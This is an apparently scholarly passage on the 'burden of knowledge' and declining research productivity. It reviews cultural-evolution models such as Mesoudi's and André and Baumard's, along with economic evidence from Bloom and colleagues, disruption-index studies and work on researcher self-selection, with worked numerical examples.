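The models so far leave out the time that learning takes. In Henrich's model, learners may copy badly, but copying a rich culture takes them no longer than copying a poor one. In Kremer's, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however much there is to learn first. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose growth equation appears in the previous section) took learning time into account in a paper called *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*.

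His argument starts from the fact that everyone is born knowing nothing, so each generation has more to learn as the stock of knowledge grows. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention, or by mastering a narrower area, which makes it harder to invent anything alone and pushes them into teams. Either way, each innovator contributes less, and growth slows unless something makes up for the loss, such as a rising number of innovators.

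American patent records fitted the argument. Over time, inventors obtained their first patent at a later age, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams. Jones's model also predicts that fields with more to learn will have more specialized inventors and larger teams, but that people will start inventing at about the same age in every field, because a field that demanded extra years of study for no extra reward would lose recruits. The patent records were consistent with these predictions too.

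Jones later found the same delay among famous discoverers, as the psychologist Alex Mesoudi reports in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011). He studied 294 Nobel prizewinners and inventors of celebrated technologies. In 1900 they were most likely to make their great advance at about 32, and in 2000 at about 38. The whole shift came from the start of their careers, since their output after 40 declined in the same way at both dates. The age at which prizewinners received their doctorates rose by about four years over the century. Longer lives did not explain the delay. It fits the burden of knowledge well, although universities could also have lengthened their degrees for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn.

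### When a career fills up

Mesoudi argued that if the time needed to learn keeps rising and lives do not get longer, people must eventually spend their whole careers learning and have no time to add new knowledge.

Suppose a researcher has 50 years for study and work, and reaching the frontier takes 20 of them, a figure that grows by one year each decade.

| Years from now | Years to reach the frontier | Years left for research | Researchers needed to match today's total research time |
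|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 1 for each today |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 250 | 45 | 5 | 6 |
| 290 | 49 | 1 | 30 |
| 300 | 50 | 0 | no number is enough |

For the first century, a modest increase in the number of researchers makes up for the lost time. After that the number needed rises ever faster, and at 300 years adding more people no longer helps. This example's pace is faster than any Jones measured. At his rate of six years a century, the same 30 years of research time would take 500 years to run out.

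Specialisation delays the point at which learning fills a whole career. If each researcher learns only half of what the frontier requires, learning takes ten years now and fills the 50-year career after 800 years instead of 300, but two people are needed to cover what one used to know. Researchers could even keep their learning time at 20 years for ever by learning an ever smaller share, working in teams of two after 200 years and teams of six after 1,000. But this assumes that the amount to learn grows by the same quantity every year. If it doubled every 15 years, as Price found for journals, keeping learning time at 20 years would require team size to double every 15 years too, reaching about a thousand after 150 years.

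Some fields have gone a long way in this direction. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, cites a study of Hollywood crews by Tinits and Sobchuk, who found that the average film employed about eight people in the 1910s and about 604 in the 2000s. The number of different job titles rose from about seven to about 283. Fuller credits may account for part of the increase. He also cites an analysis of millions of papers and patents over five decades, which found that teams became steadily more likely than single authors to produce the most influential work. Teams also create extra work that the example above leaves out, because somebody still has to understand enough of each member's part to fit the parts together.

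Better teaching helps in the same way. If teachers found a method that cut all learning time by a fifth, learning would fill the career in the example after 425 years, 125 years later than without the method. To avoid the limit altogether, teaching would have to keep improving as fast as the amount to learn grows, which at first is only about half a per cent a year. Lengthening the career by five years would postpone the limit by 50 years.

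### Mesoudi's two models

Mesoudi's first model differs from Henrich's only in making the loss in copying proportional to the previous generation's average skill, z̄. The change in average skill is then −αz̄ + β(ε + ln N) instead of −α + β(ε + ln N). Skill rises until the loss equals the gain, at z̄ = β(ε + ln N)/α, just as the stock of 500 items did in the previous section.

With the values Mesoudi used (100 people, α of 0.2 and β of 0.05), skill in Henrich's model rises by about 0.06 per generation indefinitely. In the modified model it rises by 0.26 in the first generation, then by less each time, and levels off at about 1.3. This ceiling rises slowly with population, reaching about 2.4 with 10,000 people.

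That model treats culture as a single number. Mesoudi built a second one in which people learn separate pieces of knowledge in a fixed order, as students learn arithmetic before algebra. Each person has a limited amount of effort to use over a lifetime. Copying a piece of knowledge from the previous generation takes some of it, and each attempt to invent the next piece takes more than copying one does. People copy first and use whatever effort is left to invent. About half of the possible inventions are worthless, and nobody can tell which in advance.

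Suppose, again using Mesoudi's values, that each person has 1,000 units for learning, copying a piece takes five and each attempt at invention takes ten. People in the first generation have nothing to copy, so they can make 100 attempts, and with average luck they end up with a chain of about 50 pieces. The next generation uses 250 units to copy those 50 and has 750 left, enough to add about 37 more. If everyone copies somebody of average luck, the chain reaches about 88 pieces after two generations, 116 after three and 137 after four. It stops growing at 199 pieces, because copying that many leaves only five units, which is not enough for another attempt.

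Halving the units needed to copy each piece doubles the chain's maximum length, as does doubling the budget. Cutting the units needed for an attempt at invention from ten to one raises the maximum only from 199 pieces to 200. In this model, anything that only makes invention easier brings people to the maximum sooner without raising it much.

Easy invention can even do harm when people copy everything the most successful person does. Someone who can invent several things in a lifetime will probably invent some poor ones among the good. Later pieces depend on earlier ones, so nobody can go back and replace the poor ones. Mesoudi suggests Newton's alchemy as an example of what might have spread this way. People who instead pick the best available version of each piece, whoever invented it, reach a higher ceiling.

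A larger population helps only up to a point. Mesoudi gave each step in the chain 100 possible versions. Once there are about 100 people, somebody is likely to find the best version of each step, so adding people does not help if everybody copies the best versions. If they copy the most successful person instead, adding people helps until there are about 1,000. No population can get past the limit, because each person's budget is the same whatever the population size.

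In a last variant, copying and invention both take up less of a lifetime as knowledge accumulates, copying perhaps because of printing or the internet, and invention because of new instruments and techniques. Copying a piece of knowledge takes 100 units at first and an attempt at invention takes 200, so a lifetime is long enough for only about nine pieces. These amounts fall slowly at first, then knowledge grows quickly, and it levels off when each amount reaches a minimum of one unit. This is the S-shaped curve that the previous section compared with Price's. Mesoudi needed the minimum because without it learning would eventually take no time and knowledge would grow for ever. He admits that there is less evidence that accumulated knowledge makes copying faster than that it makes invention faster, since printing did not come out of fifteenth-century mathematics.

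His best evidence that people must learn old knowledge before new comes from mathematics. British children learn counting at five to seven, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18, in the order in which people discovered them, and even master's students learn almost nothing discovered after about 1900. He acknowledges that mathematics is an extreme case. Derex describes an experiment that shows the same effect in a game. Chains of players made axes, used them to fell trees and turned the logs into totem poles. Players who inherited more had to spend more of their time remaking what they had inherited, which left them less time to invent.

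### A ceiling that more people cannot raise

André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, describe a model in which knowledge reaches a ceiling that does not depend on the number of people. They explain it with a story by the Italian writer Dino Buzzati, in which Gustave Eiffel's workers secretly keep building the tower past its planned height. The workers climb up every morning and down every evening, and the tower stops growing when the climb takes the whole working day.

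Their model treats knowledge as capital, something people invest in now because it is useful later. Each person has a fixed time L in which to develop. They can spend it learning what others know, at speed λ, creating new knowledge, at a lower speed η, or building personal capital that dies with them, such as a strong body. People always choose the investment that benefits them most at that moment. The parameter κ describes how much knowledge matters to them compared with personal capital.

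A life in this model has three stages. People first learn existing knowledge while building up personal capital. Once they have learned everything, they only build personal capital, because inventing is slower than learning was and personal capital is now the better investment. When inventing becomes just as worthwhile, they start adding new knowledge.

For each unit of inherited knowledge, a person spends 1/λ units of time learning it and 1/(ηκ) building personal capital before starting to invent. Knowledge stops growing when these two activities fill the whole period, so the ceiling is L/(1/λ + 1/(ηκ)).

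André and Baumard ran simulations with L at 30, λ at 5, η at 0.1 and several values of κ. With κ at 10, each unit of inherited knowledge takes 0.2 units of time to learn and one unit of time to match with personal capital, so the ceiling is 25. Doubling the speed of learning would raise it only to about 27, because learning takes five of the 30 units of time. If knowledge matters ten times as much to people, the ceiling is 100, learning takes 20 of the 30 units, and doubling its speed would raise the ceiling to 150. The benefit of faster learning therefore depends on how people spend the rest of their time.

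The speed of invention also affects the ceiling, though less directly. People at the ceiling do not invent anything, but if inventing were easier, it would become worthwhile earlier in life, while they still had time for it.

The formula for the ceiling does not include population size. More inventors find more things, but everybody also has to learn what the others find, which leaves less time to invent. André and Baumard call this cultural interference. Knowledge reaches the ceiling sooner in a large population, and almost reaches it within the first generation in a very large one, but the ceiling is no higher. People at the ceiling have no time left to invent, so having more of them does not add knowledge.

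Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016), in *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, obtained a similar result for a different reason. In their simulations, the number of things people can think up is fixed. Each additional person matters a great deal when that number is large and the population is small, but makes little difference once the population is large enough to have thought of nearly everything it can. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that this might explain why population size predicts cultural complexity in some studies and not in others.

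André and Baumard's first model assumes that everybody has to learn everything, which no real society requires. Their second model relaxes the assumptions. In it, knowledge makes people more productive, which gives them more resources to invest in learning and inventing. Growth speeds up at first, even in very large populations, but the time needed to reach the frontier keeps rising, and knowledge levels off as in the first model.

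They then add division of labour. Almost everyone benefits from the internal combustion engine without knowing how to build one, because a few specialists learn how and sell the result. The price of a technology can fall even as learning to make it takes longer, because the cost of training specialists is spread over more customers. In a large population this produces two possible equilibria. A society may stay stuck with little knowledge and little specialisation, or it may pass a threshold, speed up suddenly and settle at a much higher level. Population size matters again because it limits how finely people can divide the work.

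André and Baumard think history supports the view that population size matters little. Small, rich Britain industrialised before populous China, and places such as classical Greece and Renaissance Italy flourished in many unrelated fields at once, as one would expect if people there had more time and resources. These examples are suggestive, but they are not a random sample, and Britain could draw on inventions from far beyond its borders. Kremer's regions, which could not borrow from one another, suggest that population size does matter.

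### What people expect to work

A chain of learners can also stop improving because its members all share a bias. If people's mistakes are random, a larger group will include some who make fewer, but enlarging the group doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, tested this with 1,250 people recruited online. To measure what people tend to assume an arrowhead looks like, they first arranged 250 volunteers in 25 chains of ten. Each volunteer saw an arrowhead for three seconds and redrew it from memory for the next person. Such chains drift towards whatever shape people find natural, which here averaged about 103 pixels wide and 108 long.

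The other 1,000 volunteers, also in chains of ten, redrew the previous person's arrowhead in the same way and then tried to improve it. Each had four practice hunts, in which they could change the design a little and see how many calories it earned. They then submitted a final design for a cash bonus. Scores rose to a single peak of 1,000 calories, but the design that earned the peak score differed between four groups of 25 chains.

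| Best design (width by length, pixels) | Distance from the typical design (width, length) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 by 115 | 12, 8 | 950 |
| 75 by 115 | 28, 8 | 934 |
| 115 by 75 | 12, 33 | 883 |
| 75 by 75 | 28, 33 | 856 |

The further the best design was from what people expected, the worse they did, although the difference between the last two groups was not statistically reliable. The chains stopped improving by about the third person, although finding the top of such a hill should be easy. On average, they ended roughly a third of the way from the typical design to the best one. Practice still helped, since all four groups did better than people relying on memory alone would have done.

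The result matches Thompson and Griffiths's mathematical model. Each person's memory pulls the design towards the typical one, practice pulls it towards the best one, and the chain settles where the two balance. People's expectations fill in whatever they fail to see or remember, so more accurate transmission moves the balance closer to the best design, and with perfect transmission the chain would eventually reach it. The experiment's three-second glimpse makes transmission unusually poor. Biases would have much less effect in a workshop that keeps the old arrowhead or a drawing of it, so the experiment shows that shared biases can stop progress but not that they usually do.

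Expectations can also help people discover things. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, studied semantic knowledge, which means knowing what things are like and what people use them for, such as knowing that sharp stones cut. In their task, players combine up to three items to make new ones, which they can combine further. A player with ten items has 285 possible combinations, few of which work.

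The researchers recruited 1,243 people, who played alone or in groups of six whose members could see each other's discoveries. Half of the conditions showed pictures of real things, such as a stone or a log, and the other half showed abstract symbols with the same rules for combining them. With pictures, groups discovered an estimated 70 per cent more different items. With symbols, they found no more than computer players that combined items at random. People who saw pictures tried fewer combinations, and when one worked, they next tried something similar.

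In an accompanying simulation, Yaman and colleagues gave artificial players a small neural network that learned which items play similar roles. Populations that had this knowledge and copied successful players discovered roughly twice as much as populations that could only copy. Copying gave the network examples to learn from, and players used what it learned to choose better things to try.

Common sense helps in this task because the recipes follow the real uses of things. A stone and a branch, for example, make an axe. If the recipes had gone against those uses, the pictures would have misled people, much as their expectations misled them about small arrowheads. Together, the two experiments suggest that prior knowledge speeds up discovery when it fits the problem and slows it when it doesn't.

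Yaman and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Mesoudi's assumption that an attempt at invention takes the same time whatever the inventor knows, unless the whole culture has made invention quicker. Well-trained inventors waste fewer attempts, so they recover part of the time they spent learning. In Mesoudi's model, though, this would speed up the growth of knowledge far more than it raised the limit on knowledge, because that limit depends mainly on how long copying takes.

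### New phenomena and new problems

The best reason to doubt a ceiling is that technology has often passed limits that looked final. Derex explains this by separating two processes that most experiments mix up. People can refine a device that works by known principles, or they can harness an additional natural phenomenon, such as leverage or the elasticity of wood.

Refinement always reaches a limit. People can sharpen a wooden spear only until the point becomes so thin that it breaks. To improve it further, they have to use something new, such as fire to harden the wood. The bicycle developed through both refinement and new ideas. The first riders pushed themselves along with their feet. Pedals on the front wheel added leverage, and makers then refined the design by fitting larger and larger front wheels, which covered more ground with each turn but made the machine dangerously unstable.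 The chain drive solved this problem by letting a small wheel turn quickly.

Each new phenomenon can make others easier to find. People who kept fires would have noticed that heat hardens wood, softens food and makes stone easier to flake. Some discoveries lead to little for a long time because they depend on others not yet made. The Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, an effect of static electricity, but it remained a curiosity until about 1600. On this view, the number of possible discoveries grows even as people make some of them, and knowledge may advance in bursts when one discovery makes many others possible.

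Derex notes that refined solutions need not be harder to learn than crude ones. The homing pigeons' later routes, for example, were simpler than their early ones. But harnessing ever more phenomena, the kind of progress that has no technical ceiling, requires people to master ever more know-how, so the burden of knowledge grows. He accepts that the effort of learning it all can halt accumulation unless people spread the knowledge over ever wider networks.

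In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2025) model a related idea, that a society's problems change along with its solutions. They represent a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as another. The better the strings match, the more effective the technology. Longer strings stand for more complex technologies and problems.

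The society's income is the length of the problem string times the match, minus the length of the technology string times the mismatch. If both strings have ten digits and match 80 per cent, income is 8 − 2, or 6. If both have 20 digits and the same match, it is 12, so solving more complex problems can bring in more. When the strings are equally long, income is zero at a 50 per cent match, and below that the society loses resources. The society uses its income to try changing either string by adding, removing or flipping a digit. It adopts some changes at random and others only if they improve the match, and Winters and Charbonneau varied this mixture separately for technology and for problems.

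About 98 per cent of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When a society adopted nearly every change at random, technology and problems drifted apart and it always collapsed. When it adopted almost only improvements on both sides, runs lasted longest on average, but most remained stuck at strings of about 11 digits, since a close match between simple technology and simple problems leaves little reason to change. Unlimited growth was most likely when the society adopted mostly improvements but also some random changes, which disrupted the match and created room for new solutions. Even in the most successful setting, 11.4 per cent of runs survived for the full 10,000 generations.

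The 98 per cent is an average over every mixture the researchers tried, including many that no society could survive, so it does not measure the odds for real societies. The growth in the successful runs also depends on assuming that nobody has to learn anything, that a complex technology needs no upkeep if it matches its problems perfectly, and that each digit added to the problems adds the same potential income however long the string already is. The model therefore shows how problems can keep technology growing, but not whether people could keep learning what such a technology requires.

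### What decides whether there is a ceiling

The models disagree mainly because they differ on whether the time a person needs to learn enough to contribute keeps rising with the total stock of knowledge or can be kept below the length of a career. Suppose a researcher needs to know K things and each takes c years to learn, so that learning takes cK years. If c has a minimum above zero and K keeps growing, learning must eventually fill a career of any fixed length, and knowledge reaches a ceiling. Mesoudi's model guarantees a ceiling because it sets the minimum at one unit. If c instead halves whenever K doubles, learning time stays the same and does not impose a ceiling.

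The amount a researcher has to know can grow more slowly than total knowledge, because people specialise and new knowledge often replaces old. André and Baumard point out that Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones without being harder to learn, and that nobody has to study a technology's whole history to use its latest version. In mathematics, however, people still need the old results to understand the new ones.

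If the scientific literature doubled every 15 years, it grew about a hundredfold during the twentieth century, while Jones's figures show the age of greatest achievement rising by only six years. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of how much there is to learn, because many papers repeat or correct one another. Even so, this rough comparison suggests that specialisation, teamwork and better explanations absorbed most but not all of the growth.

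## Evidence that research yields less per researcher, 2010 to 2026

If newcomers have more to learn and the easy discoveries are gone, each researcher should now add less to technology than researchers did two generations ago. Economists test this by dividing the growth of a technology by the effort that went into it. Much of the debate goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. Its co-author Charles Jones also proposed the growth equation with the exponent φ.

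In their accounting, growth equals research productivity times the number of effective researchers. Suppose 100 researchers improve a product by 2 per cent a year. If it later takes 400 to achieve the same 2 per cent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

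Counting researchers is hard because laboratories also buy equipment and researchers vary in ability. Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A researcher who earns half that average income counts as half a researcher, so hiring weaker people at lower pay adds less to the total.

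### Chips, crops and medicines

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, and the rate held steady from 1971 for more than four decades. Over the same period, research effort in the chip industry grew 18-fold, counting 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. The same amount of research therefore produced one-eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. At the 2014 productivity, the researchers of 1971 would have taken about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a chip, at a growth rate of about 1.9 per cent a year.

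The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. If a firm's spending counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, research productivity falls by a factor of 8. The broadest measure gives a factor of 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but only because Intel was new in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. Leaving out firms that later disappeared would exaggerate the fall in the same way, so the researchers included early leaders such as Fairchild.

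Their other cases show similar falls.

| What improved | Period | Research effort grew by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
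| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. When research on pests and weeds is included, research productivity for corn falls by a smaller factor, 12, and for cotton it rises. Nobody records R&D spending separately for each disease, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the number of published clinical trials. The years of life saved associated with each cancer trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The productivity of drug research had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered a little with a run of new approvals.

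For the whole economy, the measure of research output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. This growth was somewhat slower in the 2000s than in the 1930s, although research effort had grown 23-fold. On average, research productivity halved every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

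Some economists had warned that such totals could mislead. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and may improve as fast as ever. The paper therefore examines single crops and single diseases. It also follows individual companies, since a product might have more researchers only because more firms make it. Research productivity, measured by growth in sales, fell ninefold on average among 469 listed American firms observed over three decades, though it rose in about 12 per cent of them.

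Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas. If the output of ideas rises with research effort to the power of three-quarters, the 23-fold increase in effort counts as a 10.5-fold increase, and research productivity across the economy still falls by a factor of about 19, rather than 41.

To compare fields, Bloom and colleagues calculate β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 per cent improvement in a technology. It equals 1 − φ in Charles Jones's equation if doubling the researchers doubles the new ideas. In chips, research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year while transistor density grew by 35 per cent, so β is 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.4. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chips improved so much faster, but each 1 per cent improvement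 reduced it by less in chips than in any other field compared.

A β of 3.4 implies that φ is −2.4, meaning that past discoveries make new ones much harder. Kremer's estimate of φ was 0.4, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier. One reason for the gap is that Kremer used population, which was growing by 1 per cent a year, while this calculation uses research effort, which grew by 4.3 per cent a year. With a β of 3.4, Charles Jones's formula for long-run growth gives only about 0.3 per cent a year if research effort grows by 1 per cent a year.

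### Percentages or absolute gains

All these findings use steady percentage growth as the standard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the choice of metric as the heart of the dispute over the paper, and some of these cases look very different when judged by absolute gains. Chip density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, an increase of about three million times. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of research added more than 160,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, and by that measure ideas about chips became easier to find.

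The choice matters much less for the other cases. Crop yields only about doubled, so measuring growth in bushels instead of percentages would cut the fall in research productivity for corn from a factor of 52 to about 26. The measure for diseases is already absolute, because life expectancy has grown by a roughly constant number of years per decade, and the measure for drugs is the number of approvals. Research productivity fell in both. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

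The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that falling research productivity does not have to slow growth. Chips improved at the same rate for over four decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

A more serious weakness is that the accounting counts any research spending that fails to raise growth as a fall in research productivity. Established companies may, for instance, do more research to protect their market position, as the paper mentions. That would look the same as ideas becoming harder to find, even if they were no harder to find.

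### Crowded fields and disruptive papers

Evidence from scientific publishing does not rely on measures of economic growth. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers a year, its most-cited works become more entrenched rather than turning over faster. They argue that researchers in a crowded field struggle to get published, read and cited unless they connect their work to well-known papers.

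This could happen because researchers can read only a small share of a large field. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can read a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only one in 500 of the papers in a field that publishes 100,000. In the larger field, readers have to work out what a new paper is about from the famous papers it cites, and they can easily skip a paper that fits none of them.

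Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot rule out another explanation. Researchers in a young field may explore in many directions until they settle on a fruitful set of central works, and that success may then attract more researchers. In that case, time would explain both the field's growth and the concentration of citations, and the field's large size would not cause the concentration.

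Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured a related quantity, disruptiveness, in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) and then in a 2023 *Nature* article. Their CD index is based on how often later works that cite a paper also cite the work it built on. Among works published in the five years after a paper, Nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index is (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ). It is 1 if all the counted works cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both.

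Between 1945 and 2010 the average disruption index for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field of science, and the average for patents fell similarly from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works published each year stayed roughly the same, so the decline reflects growth in the number of less disruptive papers.

Part of any such decline could come from changes in publishing. If 30 later works cite only a given paper, ten cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references (Nₖ), the index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. If the literature grows so that Nₖ rises to 360, the index drops to 20/400, or 0.05, even though citations to the paper itself haven't changed. The 2021 preprint therefore recalculated the trend with two versions of the index that reduce the effect of a growing Nₖ, and still found a decline.

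*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) raises a different objection. If a database records no references for a paper, it cannot count later citations to them, so Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero and the index is exactly 1 once a later work cites the paper. Databases contain many such papers from earlier years and fewer from recent ones. Suppose they make up 20 per cent of the total in an early year and 2 per cent in a late one, and every other paper scores 0.02 throughout. The average would fall from about 0.22 to 0.04 without any change in how scientists work.

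The critics found something close to this in the real data. When they accounted for the papers without references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also inspected 100 randomly chosen papers and patents without references and attributed the missing references to database errors. They recommend excluding all such works.

Park and colleagues answered with *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), which keeps the works with no references but adds a term for them to the statistical model. That term is very large, raising a paper's score by 0.69 and a patent's by 0.54. The decline over time remained but was slight in the early decades, with a 1969 paper scoring about 0.013 lower than one from 1945. The reply gives good reason to think that disruptiveness fell, but much of the raw decline is due to the missing references. Even a perfectly measured index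 would describe citing habits, and it could fall because authors now cite older work more thoroughly, while each researcher discovers as much as ever.

### Who becomes a researcher

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of the fall in research productivity happened because the expansion of research drew in less able people. Their model builds on the work of the economist Andrew Roy, in which people have different talents for different jobs and choose the job that suits them best, taking pay into account. The people most talented at research choose it even when there are few research jobs. To fill more jobs, employers have to attract people who would otherwise have done something else and who are, on average, less good at research. If the first 100 researchers have an average ability of 10 and the next 100 have an average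 of 4, the average for all 200 is 7, although nobody has become less able.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate from the earnings of researchers and other workers that this effect lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent. Bloom and colleagues thought their method already corrected for this, because weaker researchers earn less and so count for less. That adjustment works only if average pay falls along with average ability. If employers must raise everybody's pay to attract people from other jobs, average pay can hold up while ability declines, and the calculation amounts to a headcount. In a July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu report that their headcount of researchers has grown at about the same rate since 1960 as the pay-adjusted figure, which suggests that the adjustment corrected for little of the decline in ability.

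The supplement includes two checks that do not rely on earnings. The researchers compared scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures verbal and mathematical skills, for two groups of young Americans, surveyed from 1979 and from 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, the later group had lower and more varied scores. Other workers showed no such change.

Ekerdt and Wu also counted the citations to patents that inventors obtained in the first ten years of their careers. Compared with inventors who started in the 1980s, those who started in the 1990s received about 13 per cent fewer citations, those of the 2000s about 30 per cent fewer, and those of the 2010s about 43 per cent fewer. Adjusting for the technology and the number of co-inventors hardly changes these gaps. However, the comparison is between people who obtained patents in the same year, so it tends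 to compare newcomers with more experienced inventors. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, and add that the burden of knowledge might itself make the early years of a career less productive.

If falling average ability explains part of the decline in research productivity, that part is temporary. The share of workers who do research can't rise for ever, and once it stops rising, average ability stops falling. The model's long-run growth rate is the same as it would be if all researchers were equally able. But anyone who mistakes the effect of falling ability for ideas getting harder to find will underestimate that rate. Suppose falling ability accounts for 1.5 points of the 5.3 per cent by which research productivity fell each year. Then β is about 2.4 instead of 3.4, and if research effort grew by 1 per cent a year, technology would grow by about 0.4 per cent a year in the long run instead of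 0.3. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, quotes the estimate of lower ability and argues that AI removes this limit, because running more artificial researchers doesn't lower their average quality.

### Whether ideas or growth became scarcer

All the calculations based on growth assume that ideas and growth rise and fall together. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) examines the two separately. It links patents to Census Bureau records on all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. The data show the familiar puzzle that R&D spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

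However, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. So did measures that count only breakthrough patents or weight patents by citations from other firms. Among publicly listed companies, which many researchers had studied, the simple count of patents per dollar fell. These companies' share of patents dropped from 63 to 55 per cent over the period, and manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropped from 73 to 12 per cent, so studies limited to listed or manufacturing firms missed a growing share of invention.

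Fort and colleagues then estimated how a firm's patents respond when it spends more on research. The elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48 over four decades, so doubling the research budget was associated with 20 per cent more patents at the start and about 40 per cent more at the end. Because the elasticity is still below one, a firm that expands its research gets fewer patents per dollar, but the drop has become smaller. The estimates are not causal, since a firm may spend more when it has promising projects.

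The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also saw sales per worker grow faster, and the relationship was strongest in the later years. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their own patents declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less than they used to from other firms' ideas. Regulation, weaker competition or trade could also hold growth back. Such causes are disputed in American manufacturing, for example, where productivity grew by 3.3 per cent a year from 1987 to 2010 and shrank by 0.3 per cent a year from 2010 to 2023. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, blame imports that closed factories, while Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, find that the slowdown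 was spread broadly across firms.

Fort and colleagues' study is weakest in its use of patents to measure ideas. They acknowledge that firms do not patent everything they discover, and that the unpatented ideas may be both more important for growth and harder to find. Their results do not explain the medical evidence, where output was measured in years of life and the yield per trial still fell. But the results undermine the figure for the whole economy, because if growth slowed for other reasons, the 41-fold fall in growth per researcher overstates how much harder ideas became to find.

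### Four explanations

If research does yield less per researcher, the cause may be that the easy discoveries have been made, that learning takes longer, that researchers' average ability has fallen, or that scientific institutions reward safe work. All four explanations predict a falling yield, so the averages above can't distinguish between them. They make different predictions about what happens under particular conditions.

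| Explanation | The ablest researchers | If the number of researchers stops growing | If newcomers could learn twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy finds are used up | Find less than their predecessors did | Yield keeps falling as long as the field advances | Small gain |
| Learning takes longer | Start later and work more narrowly | Yield keeps falling as long as there is more to learn | Large gain, mostly in fields with much to learn |
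| Average ability fell | Find as much as ever | Yield stops falling | Small gain |
| Institutions reward safe work | Find less, because they too need grants and citations | Yield stops falling if crowding is the cause | Small gain |

If the easy finds are used up, the limit lies in the subject, and people are the bottleneck only until something else can do the research. This explanation fits the crops, where breeders keep working on the same four plants. It fits cancer research less well, since the yield per trial rose for a decade before it fell. New methods or treatments can make more easy finds possible, as one would expect from Derex's account of newly harnessed phenomena.

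The other explanations attribute the limit to different human factors. If learning takes too long or talent is scarce, machines that can be copied exactly and don't need decades of training would relieve the shortage. If institutions reward safe work, more researchers could make matters worse by publishing more papers for the same readers. Attention and the willingness to fund unusual projects would then be scarce, and the remedy would be different rules. Funders could test such rules by awarding some grants by lottery, or for longer terms, and comparing the results with those of ordinary grants.

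Longer training can explain the six-year delay that Benjamin Jones found among Nobel prizewinners and great inventors, but lower average ability cannot easily do so, because people at the very top would have become researchers whether the profession was small or large.

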